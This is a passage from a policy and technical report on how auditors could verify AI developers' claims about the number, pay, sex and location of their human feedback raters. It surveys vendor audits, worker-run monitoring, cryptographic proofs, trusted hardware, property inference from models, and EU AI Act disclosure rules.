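The large data-work vendors are in a similar position between many raters and a few developers. One thorough audit of a vendor could support claims by several of its clients and would be cheaper than a separate audit for each. Labels are also easier to trace than tin, because each can carry a code for the person who produced it even after the vendor combines it with others.

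An auditor could also compare inputs and outputs for labels. If a vendor lists 500 raters who each work 20 hours a week and produce 30 labels an hour, they could deliver 300,000 labels a week. If the vendor sold 450,000, a third must have come from faster work, unlisted people or software, and the auditor should find out which.

The mineral schemes are weakest near the mine, because a smelter's records depend on tags that someone attaches to bags of ore there. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness alleged that people were using tags from ITSCI, the largest tagging scheme in the region, to pass off ore from unapproved mines as approved. ITSCI rejected the allegations. A vendor's files could likewise contain false information from subcontractors, so an auditor would still have to contact some of the raters.

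Auditing vendors would also miss raters a developer hires directly and feedback it takes from public datasets. The developer would have to state what share of its human labels came from audited vendors to show how much the audit left unchecked.

### Monitoring run with workers

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which gave both sides equal votes in running the inspections. Short and colleagues describe it as a legally binding agreement under which brands would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safer factories. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories, and the Accord published the results for each factory. Workers could complain without going through their managers, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. Unions did this twice, and both brands settled.

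By 2020, the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in their first inspections. The figure is the Accord's own, but its inspectors returned to check repairs, and an engineer can easily see when a fire door is missing. Underpayment is easier to conceal, and the Accord did not cover wages. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Statement on the twelfth anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire* credits ten years of union campaigning with bringing a similar agreement to Pakistan.

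The Fair Food Program, which began on tomato farms in Florida, does cover wages. Large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart pay slightly more for tomatoes to supplement workers' pay, and agree to stop buying from farms the program suspends. Farmworkers helped write the rules and teach them to other workers during paid hours. The program's auditors aim to interview at least half the workers on each farm, and a hotline takes complaints all year. The program has resolved thousands of complaints. However, most of the evidence on its results comes from the program or its supporters, and nobody has tested it in a randomized experiment like the one in Gujarat.

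Interviewing half of a developer's 4,000 raters would protect those who speak up, because the vendor couldn't easily guess which of the 2,000 had complained. Estimating how many raters are genuine would take fewer interviews. A hotline would catch problems that arise after the auditors leave, such as a vendor withholding pay when a project ends.

Re:Structure Lab's *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (2022) argues that the money companies spend on audits and certificates would do more good in schemes led by workers or governments. This is persuasive for claims about working conditions, because workers know the most about them and gain from improving them. It is less persuasive for claims about headcount or the share of women, because a rater usually knows little about the rest of the workforce. A union may also want to overstate problems, just as a vendor may want to understate them,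 so someone independent should check the union's evidence too.

These schemes also need buyers willing to sign and keep their promises. Wendy's refused for years to join the Fair Food Program despite protests and a boycott. In Bangladesh, factory owners and the government pushed for control of the Accord's inspections, and in 2020 a new council that included factory owners took them over. Developers would probably resist a contract that let raters' unions stop them from using a vendor, especially if they had few alternatives for specialist work.

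### Fairwork and raters' own groups

Fairwork, a research project, is the closest thing to independent monitoring in data work. In 2025, it found that few platforms could prove their workers earned the minimum wage. It scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation, using public documents, evidence from managers and accounts from workers. It publishes the scores whether or not the platform cooperates. Platforms can't choose a more lenient scorer, which avoids one of the main problems with social audits.

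A Fairwork score would support only part of a developer's claim. It rates a whole platform, while a developer may use one well-paid project on a badly paid platform. Fairwork also doesn't try to establish how many people worked on a particular model or whether they were really doctors. An auditor could use the scores to decide which vendors to examine first, and could ask Fairwork's researchers how they reached workers on those platforms.

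Raters have also formed their own groups. Turkopticon, which dates from 2008, lets MTurk workers review the people who post tasks, including how fairly they pay. In Kenya, data workers have set up the Data Labelers Association, and content moderators have formed a union. None of these groups has access to the payout files and task logs it would need to audit a developer's claims. But they could explain to raters what a release from a nondisclosure agreement allows, and collect complaints from people who don't trust the vendor.

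Raters' associations would be less suited to checking identities. Some raters rent accounts or share them with relatives because they have no other way to get the work. An association that reported them would be acting against its own members, and would lose the trust that makes its evidence on pay valuable. A developer could instead fund an association to gather evidence on pay and conditions, with the money going through a body that neither the developer nor its vendors control. A separate auditor could check identities.

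## Can facts about raters be proved without revealing who they are?

Most of the checks described so far require someone to show an auditor personal data, such as passports, bank records or answers about ethnicity. Cryptography can reduce how much the auditor has to see by letting a vendor prove a statement about its records while keeping them secret. It can't establish that the records were filled in truthfully, so people still have to check a sample of the raters.

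### Showing that at least 1,900 of 4,000 raters are women

The invented claim is that half of the developer's 4,000 raters are women, and the suggested criterion was that women make up 48% to 52% of those who answered. If 3,950 raters answered, that range is 1,896 to 2,054 women. A proof that at least 1,900 are women would show that the lower limit is met, and a similar proof that at most 2,054 are women would cover the upper limit.

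First, an organisation called the issuer checks each rater's identity document and signs a short record of the rater's sex and country of residence. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the vendor later changed "man" to "woman", the signature would no longer match the record. Anyone who holds the record can still read it, because signing it does not hide its contents.

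Next, the vendor makes a commitment to its list, which fixes the contents without revealing them, like a sealed envelope that the vendor hands over and can't swap later. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, uses a common kind called a Pedersen commitment. For each rater, the vendor would calculate:

C = g^b × h^r

The values g and h are public, b is 1 for a woman and 0 for everyone else, and r is a secret random number. If r were left out, anyone could find b by trying 0 and 1. The vendor can't later pretend that b was different, because that would require solving a mathematical problem too hard for any existing computer.

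Multiplying all 4,000 commitments adds up the exponents:

C₁ × C₂ × … × C₄₀₀₀ = g^(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₄₀₀₀) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₄₀₀₀)

The product is therefore a commitment to the number of women, and anyone can calculate it without opening a single envelope.

Suppose the true number is 1,950. The vendor needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The vendor subtracts 1,900 from the hidden total, which leaves 50, or 000000110010 in binary. It commits to each of the 12 digits, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference. Twelve binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 4,095, so a vendor with 1,850 women could not produce valid digits for −50. Such proofs are small, and Condrey fitted range checks on 12 numbers into about 640 bytes.

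The vendor also has to prove that every b is 0 or 1, since it could otherwise enter one woman as 1,900, and that each b matches a different record signed by the issuer. The auditor, the developer and the public then learn that the list has 4,000 entries and that at least 1,900 are women, though the vendor still knows every rater's name and sex.

The vendor can commit to its labels by publishing a hash, a short string computed from data that changes completely if the data does. It hashes each label together with a random number, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash is left, which it publishes. To reveal one label out of a million, the vendor shows the auditor that label, its random number and 20 other hashes, and the auditor can confirm that the label was in the original list. If the auditor picks labels after the final hash is published, the auditor can be sure that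 the vendor didn't alter them after learning which were chosen.

The vendor could also have raters sign each label with a key that the issuer has linked to their record. A label from someone missing from the list would then fail the check. This would reveal that the developer left out the 500 low-paid raters in the earlier example, unless someone submitted their work through listed accounts.

#### Spot checks on the issuer

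The auditor now picks raters at random, and the vendor opens their envelopes. The auditor contacts these raters and checks their identities in the ordinary way. As before, 149 correct records would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 80 of the 4,000 are wrong. In the worst case, all the wrong records belong to men whom the issuer recorded as women. To stay above the limit of 1,896 in that case, the vendor would have to prove that at least 1,976 raters are recorded as women, but only 1,950 are.

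With 299 correct records, the allowance for error falls to 40 people and the vendor has to prove 1,936, which it can do. The auditor has seen the personal details of 299 raters instead of 4,000. An auditor bound to secrecy could have counted the women on a coded list much more easily. The proof is therefore mainly useful when the public doesn't trust the auditor, or when raters don't want even an auditor to have the full list.

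The commitment is useful on its own. A vendor could publish a hash of its selection log every week at almost no cost and prove years later that it hadn't rewritten the log.

### Hiding a rater's traits from the vendor

Raters may be more willing to state their ethnicity or age if the vendor never learns the answer. An anonymous credential makes this possible. It is a signed record that lets its holder prove one fact, such as being over 50, without revealing their name or the rest of the record.

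Meißner, Erb and Kargl built such a system in *PREPAMS* (2024) for psychology students who must take part in a certain number of studies. A student registers once under a real name, and the service signs a credential containing traits such as age or handedness. To join a study, the student proves that these traits qualify, without giving a name. The student's device also calculates a tag from a secret key and the study's label. Joining the same study twice produces the same tag, so the system can reject the second attempt, but tags from different studies can't be linked.

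Each completed study earns the student a digital coin. The student later cashes in several coins at once under a real name, and the service learns their total value but not which studies earned them. The student's device also adds worthless coins to bring every batch to ten, which hides the number of studies.

The researchers tested the system on a desktop computer, a tablet and a smartphone with 1,000 simulated participants. Joining a study took 0.6 seconds on average and 4.1 seconds at most, and claiming payment took 8.4 seconds on average, so speed would not be an obstacle for raters. The test can't show how many real people would lose or share their keys.

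A developer could use the tags to count people across vendors. If every vendor accepted credentials from the same issuer and used the model's name as the label, a rater who worked through two vendors would produce the same tag at both, and the developer would count that person once.

But a system that hides which work earned which payment makes pay harder to audit. Nobody could calculate a rater's hourly pay on a project from the service's records, so the auditor would have to ask raters to reveal it. A better system would probably use anonymous credentials for sensitive traits and keep ordinary named records for pay.

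### Finding the lowest pay across three vendors

Vendors may refuse to show each other, or their shared client, what they pay. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private figures without learning anything about each other's figures beyond what the result reveals.

Suppose three vendors each calculate the effective hourly pay of their worst-paid rater as a percentage of the local living wage, and get 120, 93 and 105. Each vendor splits its number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two servers run by different organisations. The vendor with 93 might send 618 and 475, which add up to 1,093, or 93 after dropping the thousands. Either part alone could belong to any number below 1,000. The servers compare the hidden numbers by exchanging further scrambled messages, and reveal only the lowest, 93.

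This result refutes the claim "none paid below the local living wage" without showing which vendor underpaid. The other two vendors each know that they didn't, but neither can tell which of its competitors did. If there were only two vendors, both would know who underpaid. If the two server operators secretly pooled their parts, they could read every figure.

Hiding which vendor underpaid is a problem because the underpaid rater is owed money. The vendors' contracts could therefore require them to show the auditor their figures whenever the result falls below 100. A vendor that underpaid also has a reason to enter 101 instead of 93. To prevent this, the computation would have to use payment data signed by the payment company and task logs the vendor had already committed to. It would still miss unpaid hours that nobody logged.

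### Did those labels train the model?

A proof about a list of raters shows nothing about the finished model unless the list can be linked to that model. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways for a developer to prove the make-up of its training data to a buyer or regulator without handing over the data.

One way was to infer the make-up of the training data from the model itself. The researchers trained 1,000 small models on data with known shares of women, then trained a classifier to recognise the share from each model's first layer of parameters. The classifier worked well for extreme shares and badly for those in the middle. When the target was about 50% women in census records, and the classifier was set to wrongly accept 5% of models that missed the target, it recognised only 13% of the models that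 met it. A claim that half the people in a dataset are women is therefore among the hardest to confirm this way.

Their cryptographic method used two servers, as in the pay example. The servers counted the women in the split data and then retrained the model on the same data, so the developer couldn't use one dataset for the count and another for the training. In principle this makes no mistakes, but retraining even small models took a lot of computation. Their third method was a compromise. The classifier checks every model, and the servers recheck those it rejects or a random sample of those it accepts.

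#### Chips that sign what they did

Special hardware called a trusted execution environment is much faster. It is a protected part of a computer that runs a program where the machine's other software can't read or change it. The chip then signs a statement of which program ran on which data. Whoever operates the computer can't see the data, and an outsider can use the signed statement to check the result without seeing the data either.

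*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses protected programs to link a dataset's make-up to a model. One program counts how often a trait appears in the dataset and signs the count along with the dataset's hash. Another trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset and the finished model. If the dataset hashes match, the model was trained on data with that make-up.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models on Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI training. Large datasets often don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where someone could alter them before they are read. As it reads each record, PAL\*M hashes it together with its position, then multiplies the hashes. The product doesn't depend on the reading order, but changes if anyone alters a record or swaps two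 of them.

| Method | Data in the tests | Extra cost | Whom a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on two servers | Sex and race in census records, sex in hand X-rays | 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic per model | The server operators |
| LAMINATOR | Sex and race in census records and photos of faces, plus film reviews | 0.4% to 2% for counting a trait, at most 0.3% for training | Intel |
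| PAL\*M | Text from novels, and instructions with answers | About 2% at most for fine-tuning, 6% for training a small model | Intel and Nvidia |

The percentages leave out the overhead of using protected hardware. Counting can also be slow if the data stay on disk. PAL\*M needed 577 minutes instead of 332 to measure one attribute of the novels, because hashing each record took almost as long as analysing it.

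None of these tests used the traits of raters. The women in the census data had not judged a model's answers. A program could count a column headed "sex of rater" just as easily, but somebody would first have to establish each rater's sex, which a census dataset already records for the people it describes.

A developer that uses RLHF would also need a longer chain of signed statements, because the labels reach the assistant through a reward model. Each statement would have to contain the hash of the previous result. PAL\*M's definitions cover training, fine-tuning and individual answers, but not reward models. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed the system so that others can add new measurements, but they leave training spread over many machines to future work, and their prototype used a single H100. If the chain omitted a training run, the developer could have used other people's feedback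 in that run.

#### Depending on the chip maker

All of this relies on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted that key could sign false statements, as Duddu and colleagues acknowledge in *LAMINATOR*. PAL\*M's security analysis excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory or swapping a GPU, and leaves defence against leaks through timing and similar signals to other work.

Those exclusions are reasonable when a company rents out computers and a stranger might break in. They are harder to accept in an audit, because the developer may own the machine and have months alone with it. Training in an independent data centre would be safer. The chip maker also has some interest in the result, since Nvidia sells chips to developers and SOMO names it among the investors in data-work companies. But it would risk far more than it could gain by forging a statement for one customer,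 so the developer's physical access is probably the greater worry.

#### Proving the training with mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust a chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that every step of a training run used the data and model the developer had committed to. It also describes proofs that a finished model performs as claimed on inputs chosen by an auditor. These take less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on how long the training took, but they can't show whose labels the developer used.

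Proving every step of training has been very slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to verify a single step for VGG11, an older image model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for language models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data, with one text at a time. These estimates fall short of proving a developer's entire training run, so protected hardware is more practical for now.

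### A perfect proof about false records

None of these tools would detect false information entered at the start. If an issuer signed records for 500 women who don't exist, the signatures would be valid, the commitments would add up and the proof would pass verification.

Duddu and colleagues concede in an appendix that secure computation doesn't stop a developer from entering the "wrong" data. They consider this harmless in their setting, because the servers train the model on whatever the developer enters. If the developer enters a different dataset with the right share of women, the resulting model was still trained on data with that share. This argument works if the developer swaps one genuine dataset for another, but not if it invents the entries for sex.

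#### Who signs the records?

The first defence is an issuer with no stake in the claim. Governments are obvious candidates, and the European Union has planned digital wallets to hold official credentials. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) asked 1,107 people which credentials they would show to websites. The exact contents of the credentials were still undecided, so the study based them on existing paper documents.

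An official credential could support a claim about a rater's sex, age or country of residence, but not about place of work and seldom about ethnicity. Many raters also live in countries that offer no such credential. A developer that required one might exclude those raters and so change the group it was trying to describe.

A private identity-checking firm could serve more countries, but a vendor that chose and paid the firm would have the same influence over it that factories have over their auditors. A common fund like the one suggested for auditors could pay the firm instead.

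#### Duplicate and lent credentials

Even an honest issuer has to prevent one person from being counted as two. In *VeilFL* (2026), a system for anonymous contributions to training, the issuer ties each account to one secret, which stays the same when the account gets a new credential. If someone uses that secret to make two different submissions in the same round, the system detects the duplication and discards both, whereas an auditor counting raters would keep one.

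This catches a person who uses one account twice, but not a person with two accounts. Someone with two passports might obtain a credential from each government. World ID is meant to close this gap by using biometric checks to give each person a single credential. But it requires raters to hand over sensitive data about their bodies, which many would refuse to do for a few hours' work.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees of such systems hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. The trade in Outlier accounts shows how hard that is to ensure. If a woman in Spain lent her credential to a man in Kenya, the proof would count one more woman in Spain, even though he gave the labels. PrePaMS pays rewards only to the person who registered, which stops students from selling credits to each other inside the system.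 That rule wouldn't stop account rental, because the owner already receives the money and passes on a share.

Vendors can make lending a key less convenient by keeping it on the owner's phone and requiring the owner's fingerprint at unpredictable moments during paid work. Like the unannounced face checks described earlier, this would fail if the owner stayed available to help the tasker.

Condrey's system addresses the related problem of whether a person wrote a text at all. The writer's computer records typing patterns and edits, and proves that they fall within the normal human range without sending them to anyone. Producing the proof for an hour of writing took 23.4 seconds. This would be far less intrusive than sending keystrokes to a vendor, which was one of the complaints against Outlier. But Condrey hasn't tested the system in live use, and it shows only that some human wrote the text,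 not which one. It also wouldn't help with raters who only click on the better of two answers.

#### Testing the enrolment

With its management's permission, an auditor can test how carefully an issuer checks applicants by sending it volunteers who make false claims. If the issuer accepts 10% of false applicants, 30 attempts have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one error.

Such a test catches a careless issuer but may miss a corrupt one, because an issuer that had agreed to approve a vendor's invented raters could still turn away every volunteer. The auditor must therefore also recheck a random sample of the credentials the issuer has already granted, drawn from the vendor's committed list, as in the example of the 299 raters.

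Several vendors may rely on the same credential issuer, so it is worth auditing thoroughly, as a smelter is in the mineral trade. If a developer says only that it "cryptographically verified" its raters, without saying who enrolled them and who tested the enrolment, readers have little reason to believe the claim.

### When the result identifies someone

Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the statement being proved, but that statement can identify a person, as with the lone rater in Luxembourg in the earlier example. Totals published over time can also reveal facts about individuals. If the number of women rises from 1,950 to 1,951 on the day a new rater joins, colleagues can infer that the new rater is a woman.

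A proof of "at least 1,900" avoids the second problem, because the statement is the same on both days. The developer could also prove that it has at least 20 raters in each of the 30 countries, without publishing a breakdown of their traits by country.

If readers need actual percentages, raters can add random errors to their own answers. Suppose each rater's device reports the true answer with a probability of three quarters and the opposite otherwise. No single report then proves anything about the person who sent it. The share of women is:

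share of women = (share reported as women − 0.25) / 0.5

With 4,000 raters, this estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too wide to test a criterion of 48% to 52%. For a country with 10 raters, the margin is more than 50 points, so the estimate is useless.

The random errors also let a dishonest participant cheat by choosing "random" values that push the result in a convenient direction. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) deals with this by having the participant and the server each supply part of the randomness. The participant commits to its part before seeing the server's, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated the report correctly. These checks would not catch a participant who lies about the true answer.

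## Can the finished model show who gave the feedback?

Vendors delete records, and a developer may refuse to hand over those it has. An auditor without records might try to infer from the finished model whose feedback trained it. Researchers have recovered some facts about training data this way, but nobody has shown that it can identify a group of raters.

### How property inference works

Property inference means estimating an overall fact about a training dataset, such as the share of women, from the model alone. It usually takes five steps:

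1. The auditor builds many datasets that resemble the developer's, each with a known share of women.
2. The auditor trains a comparison model on each one.
3. The auditor looks for features of these models that change with the share of women, such as their internal parameters or how often they use certain words.
4. A classifier learns to predict the share from those features.
5. The auditor applies the classifier to the developer's model.

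In the tests by Duddu and colleagues described earlier, the classifier did poorly when about half the census records were about women. Even when any share from 40% to 60% counted as correct, its equal error rate was 41%. That means it could be set to wrongly accept 41% of the models that missed the target and wrongly reject 41% of those that met it. Guessing would give 50%. For hand X-rays, the rate was 21%.

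In these tests, the auditor had full access to the model's parameters, but a dishonest developer could alter those parameters before the audit. The researchers altered the first layer of some models to fool the classifier, then retrained the classifier on altered examples. On census data that was about half women, the retrained classifier still wrongly accepted 22% of the altered models.

### From patients to raters

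Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, applied the idea to language models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They trained the models on conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, and then tried to recover that percentage.

Their simplest method needed no comparison models. They asked the trained model to produce thousands of medical conversations, had another model label each patient's sex, and counted the labels. When training had covered the whole conversation, the estimates for Llama 3 were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. When it had covered only the doctors' replies, they were off by 6 to 24 points.

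Comparison models reduced that error to between 7 and 11 points, but the researchers needed 35 to 42 of them and had to know which base model the target came from. When they built the comparison models on Llama 3 and the target on Llama 1, the error for true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, which is no better than always guessing 50%.

Text about a patient shows the patient's sex through words such as "her" or "ovaries", but a rater who picks the better of two answers provides only that choice. If women and men would make the same choices, no test of the finished models could distinguish one trained on women's labels from one trained on men's.

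Later training can also hide the evidence. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used preference training to shift a model's apparent mix of training data towards a chosen ratio. A related method, in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), tests whether a model learned from a particular dataset, even if someone paraphrased the data first. That could help a company show that a rival copied its data, but it wouldn't show who produced the data.

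### Why comparison models are impractical for the largest models

Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 comparison models in under three hours on a single chip, but the models were tiny. To check a leading assistant this way, an auditor would have to repeat the developer's feedback training dozens of times with the same base model, prompts and settings.

The auditor would also need labels from people of verified sex. Suppose each comparison model needs a million labels, and the share from women ranges from 20% to 80%. Even if the models share labels, the auditor needs 800,000 from women and 800,000 from men. At 30 labels an hour and $15 an hour, that is about 53,000 hours and $800,000 in pay, not counting the cost of training the models. The new raters would also have to resemble the developer's in age, country and profession, or the classifier might detect one of those differences instead of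 a difference in sex.

The developer would have to supply the base model, prompts and settings. A developer willing to do that could more easily show the auditor its rater records.

### Opinions before and after human feedback

A cheaper approach is to ask whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each question, the score is:

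score = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers / largest possible distance)

The distance depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options and the model always chose the second, the score would be 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows average scores for two base models and two models trained with human feedback:

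| Group | OpenAI, base (davinci) | OpenAI, with feedback (text-davinci-003) | AI21, base (j1-grande) | AI21, with feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

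OpenAI's base model matched moderates and poorer people best, while the model trained with human feedback matched liberals and richer people best. But the model trained with feedback matched every group less well than the base model did, including liberals. It typically gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, whereas people within any group disagree. AI21's model hardly shifted, so human feedback doesn't always move a model towards the same groups.

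Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's newer models resemble the raters in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and college-educated. This is weak evidence about who the raters were. The survey table didn't cover income or politics, and only 17% of the 19 respondents gave their nationality as American, while every comparison group was American. Almost no respondents were over 65, and the models matched that age group poorly, but so did the base models, which had no raters. The researchers warn that they can't conclude their method recovers the rater pool, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated its production models.

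*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found that such resemblances vary. It compared models' judgments in content moderation with those of individual annotators. On one dataset, a small Llama model from Meta was closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model from Alibaba was closest to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab culture. These results do not establish that either company hired mainly men from those groups.

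### Did "delve" come from Nigeria?

In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overused the word "delve" because workers in Africa had helped train it. He wrote that the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in Britain or America. If he was right, a model's vocabulary could reveal where its raters lived.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million scientific abstracts and identified 21 words that had become much more common and that ChatGPT overused. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any regional variety of English. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, but the result was inconclusive. Participants seemed to dislike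 abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated it with AI.

The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gives better evidence that human feedback contributes to word overuse. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the version with preference training used it 51.4 times, though the second had also received other kinds of training. They also recruited 400 people in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between two versions of an abstract. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

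In the reward-model formula given earlier, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.1. Training pushes a model towards higher scores, so a slight but consistent preference could have a large effect. But the experiment left out "delve" and 20 other well-known AI words, and it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward say they can't tell whether the preference comes from age, region, dialect or the task itself.

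Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tried to isolate region. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria in March 2024, after Meta had released Llama 2 but before it released Llama 3.1. Chooi assumed that Nigerians had helped to train the first model but not the second, and measured how far each model's word pairs were from written Nigerian and US English. A distance of 0 means the same frequencies and 1 means no overlap:

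| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English, but only in a relative sense. Both models moved away from both varieties, Llama 2 by 0.0033 from Nigerian English and 0.0066 from US English. These differences are tiny, and Meta changed other parts of its training between the two releases. It is also uncertain whether Meta used Nigerian raters.

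The counts for "delve" are too small to be conclusive. Llama 3.1 used it 12 times and Llama 2 seven times, in samples of similar size. Chooi's Nigerian texts used it about four times as often as the American ones, but that ratio rests on five occurrences. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked a much larger collection of news and found "delve into" most common in several Asian varieties, including Malaysian and Indian English. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Some of the recent articles may be AI-written, but the evidence so far is against Hern's explanation.

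### Other causes of the same pattern

Even if a model clearly resembled one group, the raters might not be the reason:

| Other cause | How it could produce the pattern | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer tells raters to prefer formal or tolerant answers | Dated guidelines and replies to raters' questions |
| Selection and filtering | The developer removes people who disagree with its staff or with themselves | The selection log and the removed labels |
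| AI feedback | Another model supplies the preferences | The number of human and model labels at each stage |
| Pretraining | The base model already leans that way | The base model's answers to the same questions |
| Haste | Raters anywhere treat certain words as a sign of quality | Time per label, and the same task in other countries |

Instructions alone could have a large effect. The InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and Coyne quotes them as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Raters in Manila who followed those instructions carefully could have produced a model with the opinions of researchers in San Francisco. Filtering matters too. Ghafouri and colleagues reversed many majority verdicts on harm just by removing highly inconsistent raters.

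### How much should a match count?

Suppose a developer claims that most of its raters live in Nigeria, and the auditor thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. A test then shows that the model's style leans towards Nigerian English. Suppose 60% of models with mostly Nigerian raters show such a lean, but so do 40% of other models, for the reasons in the table. The odds that the claim is true become:

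new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.40) = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a 60% chance, so the match raises the auditor's confidence from 50% to 60%. An auditor who started at 20% would end at 27%. If the model showed no lean, that confidence would fall from 50% to 40%, a drop far too small to refute the claim.

The 60% and 40% are invented, and nobody can measure the real figures yet, because that would require many models with verified raters. Running several tests doesn't solve the problem either. If the same instructions affected both the model's opinions and its vocabulary, a match on one would add little evidence to a match on the other.

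By contrast, an auditor could check the locations of 20 randomly chosen raters. If only half the developer's raters lived in Nigeria, the chance that reliable checks would place all 20 there would be about one in a million.

### Using the model to decide what to ask

Tests of the model can still help an auditor decide where to look. Suppose a developer says its Spanish-language raters live in Mexico. The base model uses Mexican and European words for "computer" about equally, but after feedback training the model nearly always uses *ordenador*, the usual word in Spain. The auditor then has good reason to ask whether a vendor in Spain did the work, whether the guidelines required European Spanish, or whether another model supplied the labels. The auditor could look for the answers in work orders, guidelines and session records.

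This works best if the developer shares versions of the model from before and after the feedback, since raters can't have caused a habit that the base model already had. The auditor should also test the reward model if there is one, because it learned directly from the labels.

The raw labels would be far more useful than any version of the model. If each label came with a rater code, a date, the prompt and both answers, the auditor could see whether groups of raters chose differently. Labels from before and after a change in the guidelines would help separate the raters' preferences from the developer's. Labels the developer had thrown out would show what its filtering changed.

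The auditor could also test Hern's idea properly, by comparing how often raters in different countries choose answers with the overused words. If raters in Nigeria chose those answers 52.4% of the time and others 50%, about 6,800 comparisons from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need more if a few people had supplied most of the labels. The auditor would still be relying on the vendor's files for each rater's country, so they would first have to check where a sample of those raters actually worked.

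## Which laws, standards and auditors could bring such an audit about?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to let an independent auditor check who its raters were. Some require developers to disclose a little about human feedback, and older laws punish false statements on almost any subject. A regulator could use these laws to test a claim about raters, though none appears to have done so.

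### What the EU's AI Act requires on paper

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 53* (European Commission, official online text) sets out the main duties. Developers must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models pose a "systemic risk", but they must still publish the summary.

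Three documents specify what developers have to write. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a standard form that developers can use for it. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the public summary.

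| Document | Words closest to human feedback | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | "how the data was obtained and selected" | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Code of Practice form | "methods and resources used to annotate data" | The same authorities, on request |
| Public summary | "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" | Everyone |

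None of the three requires a developer to state how many raters it used, their countries, their pay or how it chose them. Labels are training data, so a developer should have to explain how it obtained them. But it could probably satisfy Annex XI by writing that it used several data-work platforms, as Anthropic already does in its system cards.

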